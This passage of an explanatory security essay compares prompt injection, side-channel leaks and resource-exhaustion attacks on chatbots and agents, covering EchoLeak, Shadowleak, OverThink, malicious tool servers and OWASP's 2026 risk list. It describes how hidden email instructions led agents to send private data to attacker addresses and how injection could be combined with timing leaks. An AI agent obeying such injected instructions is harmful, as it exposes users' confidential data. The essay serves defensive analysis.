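| Who can repair it? | Operator of the service or application | Operator of the servers or reseller | Operator of the application, with some help from the model's trainer |
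| Is a perfect defence conceivable? | Yes, at a high cost | Yes, by separating caches | Not by any known training method, but an operator can cut off the routes out |

These attacks leave different amounts of evidence. A company that suspects prompt injection can search its mail for the injected instructions and its assistant's answers for strange addresses. A provider may notice a customer who sends thousands of nearly identical requests to test the cache. A network observer who only records traffic leaves nothing for the victim or the provider to find.

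But even an injection can be hard to trace. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes Shadowleak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to Gmail. An email contained hidden instructions for the agent to find private information and visit a web address containing it. The request came from the service's own servers, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring software might not have recorded it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August.

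Fixing side channels is mostly the operator's job, and prompt injection can sometimes be fixed without the model's trainer too. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak by repairing the service around the model. Reddy and Gujral recommend labelling text from outside the company so that the model treats it as information and not as instructions, which depends on how well the model follows the labels. Their other recommendations, such as removing links and images from incoming text and restricting which sites the assistant's window can contact, work whatever the model does.

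#### What a perfect defence would take

A service could hide the content of its replies from a network observer by starting every reply after the same delay, sending packets of equal size at fixed intervals, and padding every reply to the maximum permitted length. The observer would learn only that someone had used the service and when.

This would be very wasteful. If the longest reply is 2,000 tokens and the service sends 50 tokens per second, each reply takes

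2,000 ÷ 50 = 40 seconds.

After a one-word answer, the service would have to keep sending meaningless packets for almost all of that time. It could instead round each reply up to one of four standard lengths. The observer could then tell only which of the four it was, so one reply would reveal at most

log₂ 4 = 2 bits,

the equivalent of the answers to two yes-or-no questions. An agent that called its model 30 times could still reveal up to 60 bits, and more if the pauses between calls varied.

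There is no similar construction for a model that reads untrusted text. Reddy and Gujral compare prompt injection with attacks on databases, where a program can check an input against a strict format and reject anything that looks like a command. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as the same kind of text. An email that asks the reader to compile some project files might be an attack or an ordinary message from a colleague.

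An operator can still make a narrower guarantee by giving an assistant that reads outside email no means of sending data to outside addresses. An injected instruction then can't make the assistant send data out, even if the model follows it. This restriction makes the assistant less useful, since people want assistants that can open links, fetch web pages and answer messages.

### Why neither defence works against the other attack

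A developer can train a model to ignore instructions in the documents it retrieves. This might have stopped Copilot from obeying the email in EchoLeak, but a network observer doesn't give the model any instructions to ignore. A model that resists every injection still writes words of different lengths at different speeds, which leaks information about its correct answers to users' questions. A different kind of training could reduce some side channels by making answers more uniform in length.

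Padding fails against EchoLeak for a different reason. It hides a message's size from eavesdroppers, but in EchoLeak the message went to the attacker's own server. Software on that server would have removed the encryption and padding, giving the attacker the confidential details in full.

An operator needs protection against both side-channel attacks and prompt injection, and an attacker could also combine them. In principle, an injected instruction could make an assistant's reply long or short depending on a secret, and an accomplice watching the network could infer the secret from the traffic. Blocking outgoing links wouldn't prevent this, but padding every reply to the same length and fixing its timing would.

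### Attacks that are partly both

OverThink, the attack that plants a decoy problem in a document, uses prompt injection to exhaust resources. Defenses against either could therefore help, such as training the model to ignore problems that nobody asked it to solve or limiting how long it reasons.

A malicious tool can run up an agent's bill without diverting it from the user's task. Zhang, Xia and colleagues point out that research on prompt injection usually assumes that the attacker replaces that task with another. Their attack leaves the task unchanged, so a filter that looks for hijacked tasks may miss the attack.

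The same researchers scanned 3,830 public code repositories for servers and connections that link agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol. Only 71 had visible signs of any of the four types of safeguard they looked for, and none had all four. Operators may enforce limits in other software, so the scan doesn't show how many working agents lack protection.

Some requests use a lot of compute without any injection. Feiglin and colleagues distinguish their requests for very long lists and transcriptions from prompt injection because the requests are ordinary text and don't ask the model to break any rules. The attacker is the user, so there is no one else whose instructions the model should have followed.

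Active timing attacks combine prompt injection and side channels differently. In Carlini and Nasr's malicious-company scenario, the company adds text to the prompt that changes what the model writes, as in an injection. But the company can't read the reply, so it needs the side channel to get the information out.

Training the model to resist injected instructions may not help here, because the company is the application's legitimate operator and the model is supposed to follow the company's template. Releasing tokens at a constant rate would hide the delay that the company measures, but this defence would be useless if the company could read the replies, because it wouldn't need the timing.

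### Leaks that are neither

Some well-known chatbot leaks involve neither a side channel nor an injection. In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after some users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced the problem to a bug in an open-source library that its servers used to fetch account data from a cache. If a user cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the library could send the reply to the next user whose request used the same connection. The bug also exposed some subscribers' payment details.

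That cache differed from the prompt caches in the table because the server sent data to the wrong person, so nobody had to infer anything from delays. Engineers could fix the bug without slowing down the service, whereas a timing leak from a prompt cache can persist even when the software works as intended.

Chatbot websites can also send conversation data to advertising companies. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) reported in October that 21 of the 42 sites they tested in May sent conversation titles to trackers, which are scripts that outside companies use to collect data about visitors. Nine sites sent the user's exact prompt.

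The titles leaked because chatbots often use a summary of each conversation as the title of the web page, and trackers routinely collect page titles. On a news site the title is a public headline, but on a chatbot site it may describe someone's illness. The researchers' test prompts included a request for a dentist, a description of anxiety symptoms and a question about immigration status.

The count of 21 is slightly too high. The results list iAsk, a question-answering service, separately for its main site and its "companion" mode, but the total of 42 includes it only once. The data therefore show 20 of 42 sites sending titles and eight sending exact prompts, which barely changes the finding.

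Many of the sites also sent trackers the user's email address, sometimes in scrambled form. In 15 of the 21 listed cases, the same company received both the address and something from the conversation, though the researchers didn't always find an identifier connecting the two. ChatGPT sent titles to Meta and email addresses to Google. ChatGPT and Grok had removed their trackers before Bekos and colleagues began a follow-up experiment.

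The researchers accepted every cookie request and left privacy settings unchanged, so people who refuse tracking may reveal less. They also ran only one session for each type of account, which makes their comparisons between account types uncertain. The basic finding is better supported, because they could read the titles and prompts in the data leaving the browser.

Padding wouldn't help, because the tracker receives readable text, and neither would training the model. The site's operator can remove the trackers or give every conversation page the same title. Du and colleagues describe a similar leak in which search engines could find ChatGPT conversations that people had shared through a link. OpenAI responded by letting users choose whether their shared conversations appeared in search results.

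### How OWASP classifies the risks

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation usually known as OWASP, publishes a widely used list of the ten main security risks for applications built on language models. OWASP (2026) released the current edition in August. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
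3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

Resource exhaustion belongs under unbounded consumption, which ranked tenth in OWASP's 2025 list and explicitly included denial of wallet. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* attributes the category's four-place rise in the 2026 list to the growing risk of outages and large bills from models that reason at length and from shared computing clusters.

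Side channels don't have their own entry. Cyber Security News lists "side-channel timing" under sensitive information disclosure, which is a sensible place for it. The article isn't very reliable, though, because its table ranks unbounded consumption tenth while its text describes a four-place rise, which agrees with SC Media's ranking of sixth.

The previous OWASP edition mentioned side channels under a different entry, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*. In one scenario there, an attacker gets past input filters and uses a side channel to obtain information about the model. This threatens the model's owner, but the scenario doesn't cover an observer who wants to know what someone asked a chatbot.

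OWASP's ranking method may place side channels too low on the list. According to Cyber Security News, votes by practitioners count for about 75% of the ranking and recorded incidents for about 25%. The project collected 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) notes that even prompt injection has relatively few recorded incidents and ranks first because of the practitioners' votes. An attack that leaves no trace will produce almost no recorded incidents. A low position on the list is therefore weak evidence that side channels are harmless, though it suggests that practitioners consider other problems more urgent.

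The categories also overlap. Reddy and Gujral match the steps of EchoLeak to five entries in an earlier edition, including prompt injection, excessive agency and sensitive information disclosure. INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, uses a category that predates language models, command injection, in its record *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). OverThink would fall under both prompt injection and unbounded consumption, and the two entries suggest different repairs. Cyber Security News reports that OWASP's guide advises developers to limit the damage a compromised model can do instead of trying to build one that "cannot be fooled". This is good advice for EchoLeak and OverThink, but it doesn't address a network observer, who doesn't need to fool the model.
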